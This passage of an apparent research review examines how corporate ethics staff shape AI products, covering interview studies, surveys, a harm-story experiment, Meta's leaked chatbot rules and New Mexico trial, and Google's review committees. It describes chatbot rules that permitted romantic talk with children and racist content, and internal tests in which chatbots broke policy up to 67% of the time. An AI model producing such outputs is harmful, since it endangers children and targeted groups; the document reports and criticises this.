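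The risk can be greater for people who belong to the groups a product harms. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said that people with marginalised identities were often the most committed to this work because they had experienced discrimination themselves, so it "hits differently". Some of the resistance she met reminded her of racist and misogynistic online forums, and she felt she had to answer politely.

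An advocate in the study by Duran and colleagues had grown up in East Africa and drew on this to point out cultural gaps that coworkers missed. Early in their career, the advocate carefully prepared a presentation with managers about what customers wanted and gave it to an executive. The executive took it as an accusation that the technology was racist and rejected the whole premise. If people with this kind of knowledge stop speaking up, a company may lose its best chance of noticing a harm before customers or journalists do.

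Frequent reorganisation makes this work harder because ethics staff rely on personal relationships, which they may have to rebuild each time a company rearranges its teams. James, the intern who looked for evidence against engagement, had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. Several people interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* lost their jobs before or after their interviews. One said that the work of such teams "really can be wiped out overnight".

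### Who is missing from these studies

Interview studies include only people who agree to take part, and many of those with the most to tell aren't free to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Some refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who did take part might be unusually frustrated and make ethics teams look weaker than they are, or unusually committed and overstate what they achieved.

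The questions may also have influenced the answers. Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in "organizational barriers and challenges", so it isn't surprising that they heard about many. Ahlawat and colleagues asked about strategies as well as challenges, which gave people more opportunity to describe success, but still found that product teams usually had the final say.

Because the researchers keep the companies anonymous, readers can't compare an interviewee's account with that company's published list of harms. They also can't tell how many companies appear in more than one study, so four studies that agree could be partly describing the same few employers. The companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics* were mainly social media businesses and firms that sell software to other organisations, so its findings may not apply to the teams that assess catastrophic risks at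 OpenAI or Anthropic.

Only nine of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia. Some research describes Asian practitioners as enthusiastic about technical progress and less concerned about responsible AI, but there is far too little evidence to draw a conclusion about a whole continent. The shortage of studies also leaves a large gap in what is known about companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu, whose published policies differ from those of American companies.

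Researchers have rarely observed these disputes directly. Three of the 161 studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Ali and colleagues observed for about 40 hours, but at talks, conferences and webinars rather than in product meetings. An interviewee may sincerely remember an ethics review changing a launch when the product manager had already decided to change it for another reason.

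These studies include very few managers who refused a request, though their accounts would be especially useful. Some may have had good reasons, such as weak evidence of harm or a fix that would have made the product worse for most people. Ali and colleagues did interview Siva, a director at a large technology company who didn't work on ethics. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was "well-managed". Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

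The same researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some products may reach the public without any dispute with ethics staff, because the product manager doesn't know those staff exist.

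## Surveys and experiments on which harms people recognise

Ethics staff can only argue about a harm that somebody has noticed. Surveys and experiments help explain who notices which harms, because researchers can ask many people the same question, including engineers who would never volunteer for an interview about ethics. The answers depend a good deal on how researchers recruit participants and what they ask.

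### Practitioners and the public

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) asked three groups of people in the United States which values matter most in an AI system. Most of these values correspond to a harm, as fairness does to discrimination.

| Group | People surveyed | Left after attention checks | How the researchers found them |
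|---|---|---|---|
| General public, matched to the US census | 743 | 516 | A survey company |
| Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data | 755 | 607 | A crowdwork website |
| AI practitioners | 175 | 140 | 156 through an open call on Twitter, 19 through mailing lists at a large technology company |

Each person first chose the five most important of 12 values. Safety was the public's most common choice, at 76%, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

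People then rated some of the values for a particular product, such as a bank's system for rejecting loan applications. Practitioners gave most values lower ratings than the public did. Once the researchers had adjusted for demographic differences, practitioners also rated fairness slightly lower, even though they were more likely to put it in their top five. Both results can be true because people have to rank values to choose five, but not to rate them one at a time. A company that wanted to know whether its engineers worry about discrimination could therefore get different answers depending on how it asked.

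When fairness conflicted with performance, respondents tended to prefer performance in products that diagnose disease or recommend films, and fairness in products used for loans or advertising.

About 52% of the practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. Women and Black respondents rated most values as more important than other people did, and there were fewer of them among the practitioners, which explains about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to choose fairness over performance. Most of the gap between practitioners and the public remains unexplained, partly because the survey didn't cover how people understood each value. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) follows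 up with interviews about practitioners' reasoning.

Jakesch and colleagues warn against treating the public's ranking as a guide to what companies should do. A majority may give low priority to a harm that affects only a minority.

### Surveys that disagree

The four surveys of practitioners' priorities in the review by Deng and colleagues disagree about fairness and transparency. By the review's account, both ranked high in the surveys by Jakesch and colleagues and by Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*. They ranked lower than concerns such as safety and accountability in the other two, by Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024) and by Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*

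The figures from Khan and colleagues don't support the review's finding that privacy came first in every survey. The practitioners they surveyed put transparency first, privacy fourth and fairness seventh, near the bottom of the list. The differences are smaller than the ranking suggests. Of 52 practitioners, 45 endorsed sustainability, which came second, and 39 endorsed fairness.

The surveys also differ in whom they reached and what they asked.

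| Survey | Respondents | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 140 US practitioners, mostly from Twitter | Which five of these values matter most? |
| Khan and colleagues | 99 practitioners and "lawmakers", including lawyers, in 20 countries, found through industry contacts, law forums and social media | Is each of these 21 principles significant? |
| Pant and colleagues | 100 AI practitioners | How aware are you of AI ethics, and what makes it hard to apply? |
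| Olson and colleagues | 217 software workers from a paid survey website, about a third of them living in Africa | Which ethical issues are present in your employer's software? |

The studies could easily disagree about fairness because they sampled different people. An open call on Twitter for a survey about AI values probably attracts people who already follow debates about bias, and those who answered this one were unusually liberal. A paid survey website reaches testers and project managers who may never have read about the subject. All four groups of researchers acknowledge that their samples limit what they can conclude.

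A survey's questions matter at least as much as its sample. Someone who works on accounting software may care a lot about discrimination and still not report any at work, so a low count in the survey by Olson and colleagues doesn't show indifference. Results also depend on which options a survey offers. Olson and colleagues used a list of issues that other researchers had drawn partly from users' complaints in app reviews, and it included accessibility for disabled people. When respondents described problems in their own words, accessibility came second, after privacy. The 12 values in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues didn't include accessibility, and the nearest option was inclusiveness. To separate the effects of the sample and the questions, researchers would have to give the same questionnaire to practitioners recruited in several ways.

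### What software workers object to

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software workers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They provided no list and let people decide what "ethical" meant. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents.

The most common concern was military use, which 17 people raised, five of them because of navigation software for autonomous drones. Fourteen people raised privacy, 13 advertising and 11 surveillance. Only three mentioned inequality and three job losses. Many of these people objected to a product's purpose rather than a fault in it. An engineer who doesn't want to help build weapons would struggle to express that if the only choices were fairness, transparency and performance.

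How companies responded to employees' concerns depended largely on how much they would have had to change. One engineer reported a possible error in safety software for construction cranes. Managers, already nervous after several serious crane accidents, investigated and found a data entry mistake. The same engineer was also told to round down the map coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested marking borderline cases for a further check, but the client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. An employee of a payday lender saw no point in objecting, since the problem was the business itself: "It's not really a concern you can raise."

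Refusing to do the work sometimes succeeded. A man who worked on hospital software refused to take part in a rushed update that might endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Others resigned, and their companies replaced them. People with savings or no dependents found it easier to take these risks than people whose visas depended on their jobs.

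Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their counts don't show how common any concern is. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time. Widder's later work includes the story of a woman who asked for a choice of skin colours in virtual-reality software. She seems to have been one of these interviewees, so the two studies are not fully independent.

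Two surveys give a rough idea of how common ethical concerns are in software work. Researchers in Oslo surveyed 421 developers in 2024 and found that over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). In the survey by Olson and colleagues, 38% of those who answered had been asked to contribute to software they considered unethical.

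Olson and colleagues also asked people who had seen ethical problems how often telling senior colleagues about them had influenced the final product. Only 27% answered "rarely" or "never", a much more encouraging result than that of the interviews with ethics staff. But employees were judging their own influence and may not have known what else changed a manager's mind. Black respondents reported more influence than white ones, but the largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so the difference could come from their workplaces.

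### An experiment with stories of harm

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tried to change which harms people notice. They began by observing about 22 hours of meetings at a technology company. The company had a supportive governance team, training and templates for assessing harm, but its data scientists mostly ignored them. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

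The researchers suspected that people had grown used to news stories about biased hiring or policing and thought them irrelevant to their own work. They built a system that uses a language model to write "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of harm caused by the reader's own product. The stories are meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the one disabled employee who depends on it.

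To find people without a strong interest in ethics, the researchers advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general. They received 291 responses, screened out people with a high interest in responsible AI, and got usable results from 29 practitioners. Five of the 29 still turned out to be committed advocates of responsible AI.

Each participant looked for harms in a project of their own, using two of Microsoft's fairness goals, allocation and stereotyping, in random order. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, some participants got two sticky stories and the others got two baseline stories of similar length that a language model had written from a single simple prompt.

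The researchers then sorted the harms using an existing taxonomy, which is much like the list by Shelby and colleagues and includes allocation and quality of service. The table gives averages per person.

| Measure | Baseline group, no stories | Baseline group, with stories | Sticky group, no stories | Sticky group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
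| Categories of harm | 1.23 | 0.31 new ones | 0.81 | 1.38 new ones |
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |

Sticky stories led participants to add one harm each on average, while baseline stories led them to add none. Sticky stories had a larger effect on the variety of harms listed. One participant, who worked on code generation, said he didn't really believe in responsible AI and listed no harms. After reading the stories, he accepted that his system might work badly for code written by people who don't use English. He could understand such problems, but had thought of them as "just tool issues" and hadn't realised they belonged in a harm assessment.

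One weakness of the design is that the task without stories always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the task with stories, though this applies to both groups. The sticky group also began with fewer categories, so it had more left to find, but the difference in new categories remained after the researchers adjusted for this. A more serious problem is that the researchers used closely related lists of harms to generate the sticky stories and to score the answers, so some of the extra variety may have come directly from the stories. However, the researchers saw participants try to copy a story as their answer only in the baseline group.

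A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better. The researchers didn't test whether the added harms were likely to happen, and a company that tested for every dramatic possibility might neglect more ordinary problems. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the five qualities of a sticky story. The lift story ends with fines and settlements costing the company millions, so some readers may have responded to the legal risk rather than to the trapped man.

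Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six from the sticky group described changes such as recruiting a more diverse group of people for data collection, checking training data more carefully and rewriting a product's terms and conditions. Of the three from the baseline group, one had changed nothing, one had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, and one had plans but hadn't acted on them. This is weak evidence that the stories changed anyone's work, because so few people replied and nobody checked what they said.

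### Testing how a company chooses

Controlled experiments like this are rare. Deng and colleagues found only two among the 161 studies they reviewed. People who don't care about ethics seldom volunteer, as the effort to recruit those 29 participants shows. Companies also have little reason to let outsiders vary how they review products, especially if the results might later appear in court.

The existing experiments test individuals working alone. In a company, an engineer who lists a new harm may have to persuade a product manager with a deadline and a lawyer who objects to the wording. Nahar and colleagues' participants didn't have to persuade anyone and lost nothing by adding a category, so their results don't show which list a company would adopt when two of its teams disagree.

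Researchers could test this with mock review panels, each with a product manager, an engineer, a lawyer and an ethics specialist. Every panel would get the same file on a companion chatbot, including evidence that some users find it hard to stop talking to it. Panels would also get two draft lists of harms to test before launch, one from the product team and one from the ethics team, with emotional reliance only on the ethics team's list. Each extra category would delay the launch, and the product manager would earn a bonus for launching on time.

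In half the panels, chosen at random, the ethics specialist could only give advice, while in the other half the product could not launch without the specialist's signature. Members would privately write down their preferred list before the discussion, so that researchers could see who changed their minds. Researchers would mainly measure whether emotional reliance stayed on the final list and whether the panel demanded a change to the chatbot.

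If the signature doubled the share of panels that kept the category, from 30% to 60%, researchers would need about 42 panels of each kind, or 336 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is affordable, though finding enough lawyers and ethics specialists would take work. Strangers in a mock panel don't have to protect their careers or keep working together afterwards, so the specialist might find it easier to refuse than in a real company. A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning its own products to one of the two rules for a few months, if it were willing to risk a veto on some launches.

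## Leaked rules and court records from Meta

A mock panel can't reproduce an argument among colleagues who have a product to launch and a chief executive to satisfy. The best records of such an argument come from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In 2025 Reuters saw the company's internal rules for its chatbots. The state of New Mexico, which was suing Meta over harm to children, later obtained emails and messages staff wrote while the company was developing AI companions.

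### Rules made of examples

The rules were in a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which replies to treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters investigation. The document listed sample requests and replies, marked acceptable or unacceptable.

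| Subject | Marked acceptable | Marked unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | "Romantic or sensual" conversation with a child; admiring descriptions of a child's looks | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Other hate speech |
| False information | An article claiming that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, with a note that this is untrue | The same article without the note |
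| Violent images | A boy punching a girl in the face; an elderly person being kicked | One small girl impaling another; death or gore |
| Images of celebrities | Taylor Swift holding an enormous fish, in reply to a request for a topless picture | The topless picture |

Most of these boundaries depend on something a reviewer can see, such as a disclaimer, blood or a particular phrase, which makes them easy to apply consistently. But a reviewer who followed the rule on children exactly would have approved replies that almost any parent would find alarming.

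Meta wrote in the standards that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". This principle is reasonable for a clumsy joke or a dull answer, because a company can't train a model to avoid every imperfect reply. It is a poor defence of the passage on children, because the purpose of a rule there was to set a minimum standard.

Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots produce some of this material. She distinguished between a platform letting a user post something offensive and a company's own product writing it. Meta may have carried over habits from moderating users' posts, which would fit Bowker and Star's account of long-lived categories, but Reuters didn't report how the drafters chose their examples.

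### What approval by the chief ethicist means

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the standards, including its chief ethicist. Reuters didn't report who wrote the passage on children, or whether everyone who approved the document had read that passage. The chief ethicist might have missed it, objected and lost, or agreed to it after getting something worse removed.

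In September 2025 the US senator Edward Markey wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how staff added examples to the standards and who approved them. Markey (2025) also asked whether the people who test chatbots by trying to make them misbehave had access to the standards. The answers would show much more about the ethicist's influence than a list of approvers does.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions in August, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies already banned content that sexualises children, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to provide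 the new version.

Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports a somewhat different explanation from the company, that the passages were hypotheticals rather than actual policy. That is hard to reconcile with the document's purpose. Contractors learn what a policy means in practice from its examples, so a hypothetical example marked acceptable is an instruction to them. An honest mistake is possible in 200 pages, but three departments would have had to miss it. Markey added that Meta had used the guidelines internally and changed them only because of the Reuters report.

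If Stone's account is right, Meta had two definitions of the same harm, because its policy prohibited sexualising children while a set of training examples permitted some of it. Researchers who compare companies' published policies would have found only the prohibition, however carefully they coded the text. This is a serious limitation of such comparisons.

### The argument over romantic chatbots

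The New Mexico documents, which became public on 26 January 2026, concern a dispute from early 2024, when Meta was releasing chatbots designed as companions. Reuters' account, published by DZRH News as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), doesn't directly connect this dispute to the wording of the Content Risk Standards, so the two are best treated separately.

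In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic chatbots portraying people under 18. Sinha did not think this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

In February an employee, whose name is redacted in the filing, relayed Zuckerberg's reported view that adults should not be able to have romances with underage characters and that companions should not have "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers. He appears more permissive in a summary of a meeting on 20 February, according to which he wanted to emphasise choice and "non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to let adults have racier conversations about sex.

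In March two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that they and others had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". The employees also mentioned that staff were working on romantic chatbots for users under 18.

Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, also thought Meta's approach was unwise. In an email, he worried that sexual interactions might become the main way teenagers used the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that. Although Clegg was among the most senior people at the company, he based his argument on its reputation and the likely backlash, much as the ethics staff in the interview studies do.

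The messages describe three separate disagreements with different results, but New Mexico's attorney general concluded simply that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's advice.

| Question | What staff wanted | Position attributed to Zuckerberg | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can adults have romances with chatbots that portray minors? | No | No | A message from an unnamed employee |
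| Can minors use romantic or sexual chatbots? | Some safety staff objected to these companions | No "explicit" conversations, at least for younger teenagers | The same message |
| Can parents turn the chatbots off? | Yes | No | An employee's account of what the generative AI group's leaders said |

Zuckerberg apparently agreed with Sinha and Davis about underage characters. They had written in January and the message about Zuckerberg dates from February, so they may have influenced his decision, but he may already have held that view. The *Wall Street Journal* found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters, so either the company never turned the position into a rule or it failed to enforce the rule.

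The clearest evidence that staff were overruled concerns parental controls, but Zuckerberg's own role is less certain. He is supposed to have told the generative AI leaders that he had decided against the controls. They told an employee, who passed this on in a message to a colleague. The filing contains nothing written by Zuckerberg, and the leaders may have cited his decision to end the argument, whether or not he had made one. The message does show that staff asked for the controls and that the leaders of the product group refused.

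Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, about 19 months after that exchange. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until the new version was ready. By then the newspaper reports had appeared and members of Congress had complained, so outside pressure is a better explanation for the change than the staff's earlier work, though that work may still have helped Meta to respond.

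Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even the selected messages showed Zuckerberg setting limits. He was right about the limits, which the Reuters headline omits, but they don't resolve the complaint about parental controls.

### What the court decided

New Mexico filed its case in December 2023, before the companions came out. It was mainly about adults using Facebook and Instagram to exploit children and about what Meta had told the public. The state got chatbot records included only after a hearing on 7 November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

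Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company had deceived nobody because it had repeatedly warned users that harmful material gets past its safeguards (Poritz, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*, 2026). On 24 March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law (PBS News, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, 2026). It counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total.

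Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury. He ruled that Meta had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's rights or welfare, in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people's mental health problems. A case briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), puts the combined award at $942 million. Meta has said it will appeal, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

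Very little of the judgment concerns chatbots. One paragraph of the findings describes testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse chatbots. Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet had expressed "exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He considered this misuse foreseeable.

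Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also prevent adults there from simulating such interactions with a minor, a restriction close to the one Sinha and Davis wanted in January 2024. Biedscheid made no finding about who set the chatbot rules or whether Zuckerberg overruled anyone, so the judgment doesn't confirm the attorney general's account of the dispute.

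The state also asked for a child safety monitor. Biedscheid refused, using Meta's analogy of its platforms as a factory and the harm to children as pollution. An ordinary monitor measures known pollutants against a set limit, but the state's monitor would also have chosen which pollutants to test for and how much of each was acceptable. Biedscheid was unwilling to give an outsider that much power to define harm. He instead wrote specific requirements and told Meta to report on them twice a year for five years.

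### Harms that Meta had already measured

The judgment has more information about social media than about chatbots, because the court heard a lot about Meta's internal research. A 2018 report described features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". In June 2019, a test of inappropriate contact with children on Instagram found that teenagers made up 26% of the people the company recommended to "groomers", adults who try to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram over a week showed behaviour associated with "problematic use".

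Meta's researchers had therefore identified and measured these harms. The judge found that Meta had nevertheless knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. This is consistent with interviews in which ethics staff described measuring problems they couldn't get fixed. However, Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental illness, although the judge thought the experts had set aside too much relevant evidence. He also credited Meta with significantly improving its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit.

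Definitions also affected what Meta told the public. The company regularly reports the prevalence of content that breaks its community standards. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert on reducing harm from social media, testified that these reports measure how well Meta detects violations, not how often users encounter problems such as sexual exploitation. The judge found that the reports did not adequately inform young users about the risks.

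A chatbot test based on the Content Risk Standards would have a similar weakness, since it would pass any reply that the rules wrongly allowed. Meta's chatbots apparently did badly even by the company's own policies. Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which the chatbots broke content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That is the worst result, and companies often design such tests to provoke bad replies, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the failure rate in ordinary conversations.

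### A team that worked on bias

A company can limit an ethics team by deciding which harms it works on. In March 2021 the journalist Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Facebook's Responsible AI team, which Meta later broke up, concentrated on bias, such as whether a model was less accurate for some groups of users than for others. Misinformation and political polarisation were outside the team's remit, even though the company's own researchers had found that ranking posts for engagement could make polarisation worse.

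Hao argued that bias was a convenient subject because work on it didn't threaten the company's growth, as Metcalf, Moss and boyd would expect. Misinformation was outside the team's remit, but other Facebook staff dealt with it. Bias is also a real harm that deserves specialists. It is more telling that product teams didn't have to use the fairness tests the team had built.

A former researcher told Hao that policy staff once blocked a system for detecting medical misinformation. The system had reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, but it affected conservative users more than liberal ones, which the policy staff considered unfair. The fairness team's guidance did not require equal effects on groups that share different amounts of misinformation. If the account is accurate, people outside the team redefined its central concept, fairness, and used it to stop a safety measure.

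### Automating the reviews

In May 2025 Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported for NPR, the American public radio network, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. They had obtained internal documents describing the change. Until then, human assessors had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. A person would review the project only in some cases, such as when the team asked for a review.

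Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex problems. But according to the documents, Meta was also considering automating decisions in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta makes so many small changes that people who had to review them all might approve most without much thought. Software can apply the same questions every time and leave the experts free for difficult cases. But under this system, it is often the product team that has to recognise which cases are difficult. The data scientist who told Nahar and colleagues that a project raised "no responsible AI concerns" would presumably have answered a questionnaire the same way.

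Automated review also depends on the definitions it is given. If Meta had used software to check a romantic chatbot for teenagers against the examples in its 2025 standards, the software could have approved the chatbot and correctly followed the rules. A human assessor might have approved it too, but could have asked why those rules existed.

### Who held which power

The table lists who could define a harm, judge a case and stop a launch in each episode, as far as the records show.

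| Episode | Define the harm | Judge a case | Stop or delay a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI team, to 2021 | The team wrote guidance on fairness; policy staff used their own definition | Product teams that chose to run the tests | Policy staff, who blocked a misinformation detector |
| Romantic chatbots, 2024 | Safety staff proposed limits; Zuckerberg reportedly wanted looser ones | Not shown | Safety staff apparently could not; leaders of the generative AI group refused parental controls |
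| Content Risk Standards, 2025 | Unnamed drafters, with approval from legal, policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist | Staff and contractors who built and trained the chatbots | Not shown |
| Automated risk reviews, 2025 | Not shown | An AI system in most cases, people in the rest | Human assessors before the change; fewer of them afterwards |
| Court order, 2026 | The judge, for New Mexico | Meta first, then the court if the state objects | The court can impose further requirements or penalties |

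Specialists in a harm had the most say over its definition, but others could overrule them even there. Before 2025, Meta's human risk assessors, who were outside the product teams, could hold back an update. More vetoes don't necessarily make products safer, because a veto can block a protection as easily as a dangerous feature, as the misinformation detector shows.

The episodes involve different products and different people over several years, so the table can't show a single settled system. It's unclear whether the order on chatbots will change much in practice. It applies only in New Mexico and, as ABC News noted, sets no deadline for Meta. If Meta provides the required bond, the five-year compliance period will pause during an appeal.

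### What leaked and litigated records can prove

Internal messages have an advantage over interviews because staff wrote them before they knew how the dispute would end or who would read them. They also have an advantage over a company's published reasons for a decision, which its lawyers and press officers have had time to improve. Sinha's message shows that the head of child safety policy objected to underage romantic characters in January 2024, so Meta can't plausibly say that nobody had thought of the problem.

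One authentic message is enough to show that somebody gave a warning, even if the documents were selectively released. Selective release is a much bigger problem for claims about what usually happens. To find out how often Meta overrules its safety staff, a researcher would need a list of all their disputes, including those the staff won. Neither an attorney general who wants to win a case nor an employee who leaks a document out of anger has much reason to publish the staff's wins.

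A message reaches the public only if somebody writes it down instead of raising it in a meeting, the company keeps it, and a judge orders the company to hand it over, as one did with the chatbot records in November 2025. Legal privilege does not always keep a message secret. On 9 February 2026, the day of the opening statements, Biedscheid ordered Meta to produce a document it had withheld as privileged (Hughes, 2026, *Meta ordered by New Mexico to issue internal document in addiction case*). The state's lawyers then choose what to file, and journalists choose what to quote.

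A trial corrects some of this selection because the other side can introduce its own documents. The 18.3% figure for problematic use, for example, comes from a presentation that the judgment lists as a Meta exhibit. The January 2026 filing was one-sided, but it is still the main source on the 2024 dispute because the judge didn't resolve what had happened. Meta has the surrounding messages and could publish them to support its charge of cherry-picking. It may have good legal reasons not to, especially during an appeal, so its decision not to publish them shouldn't count as an admission.

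The records also can't show that Meta is worse than its competitors. Outsiders know more about Meta's internal arguments because journalists and prosecutors have examined it so closely. OpenAI or Google might look better or worse if a court released their staff's messages about emotional reliance or manipulation.

Exposure can also change what a company is willing to study. Hughes and Swift (2026) report in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* that Zuckerberg asked senior managers in September 2021, during a public outcry over Meta, whether the company should stop researching harms to users' mental health. The New Mexico judgment cites internal studies of teenagers from August 2022 and June 2023, so some of the research continued. The judgment can't show which studies Meta cancelled or never began, or which objections its staff now raise only in conversation.

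## Google's ethics and responsibility teams, 2018 to 2026

The documents from Meta record a few arguments in detail, but they involve different teams and products. Google's history allows a longer comparison, because the company has reorganised its ethics and responsibility staff at least five times since 2018. Some of these staff have worked beside researchers and others beside compliance officers. In August 2026 about 90 of them learned that they would join the organisation that runs Google's lobbying. If a team's place in the company affects decisions about harm, those decisions should have changed after these moves. The evidence comes mostly from news reports and Google's own publications, which cover the moves much better than the decisions.

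### Thirty people and 500 reviews

Google set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The team checked projects against the company's new AI Principles, which often required judgement. The first principle, as given in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), committed the company to consider a broad range of social and economic factors and to proceed where the likely benefits outweighed the risks. Reviewers therefore had to weigh possible harms against promised benefits, and the product team usually knew more about the benefits than they did.

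Early reviews changed some of Google's plans. In December 2018 Kent Walker, the head of global affairs, reported more than 100 completed reviews of "projects, products and deals". Some of them led Google to modify its research on visual speech recognition (software that reads lips), according to VentureBeat. Google also decided that year not to release general-purpose facial recognition tools for other companies to build on, "despite potential business opportunities", according to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*. Neither account shows who objected or how much the Responsible Innovation team influenced the result.

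By the end of 2023 the team had about 30 people and had completed more than 500 reviews in a year, according to BTW Media. It was part of a larger effort. Google had reported in *An update on our work in responsible innovation* that more than 200 employees had full-time roles in responsible AI practices.

Most product teams did not have to consult Responsible Innovation. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary outside sensitive areas such as biometrics, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*. A voluntary review can miss the projects that need it most, because teams can skip it if they think their product is harmless or fear a delay. Google's figure of 500 reviews, like Microsoft's 450, doesn't show how often reviewers refused a launch or changed a product.

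### Products that Google refused

The best-documented refusals came from committees rather than from the Responsible Innovation team. In September 2020 a financial company wanted Google Cloud to help it decide whom to lend to. Google Cloud thought AI-based credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year, but a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, which staff called Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the project. According to Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), which carried a Reuters investigation, the committee reasoned that a system that learned from past lending risked repeating discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. The committee also ruled out every other deal related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem.

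Earlier in 2020 the Advanced Technology Review Council, a company-wide panel of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers, had held back new services that read people's emotions. The council decided that these services could be culturally insensitive, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. A second Google Cloud committee then began to review a 2015 service that sorted photographs of people by whether they showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise.

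The credit decision nearly passes the test for influence. Google had a client and a business case, the committee objected because of a particular harm, and Google gave up the work. However, the account comes from executives who helped run these bodies and had reason to present them well. Jen Gennai, who founded Responsible Innovation, explained the ruling on emotions to Reuters, but her explanation doesn't show that her team caused the ruling.

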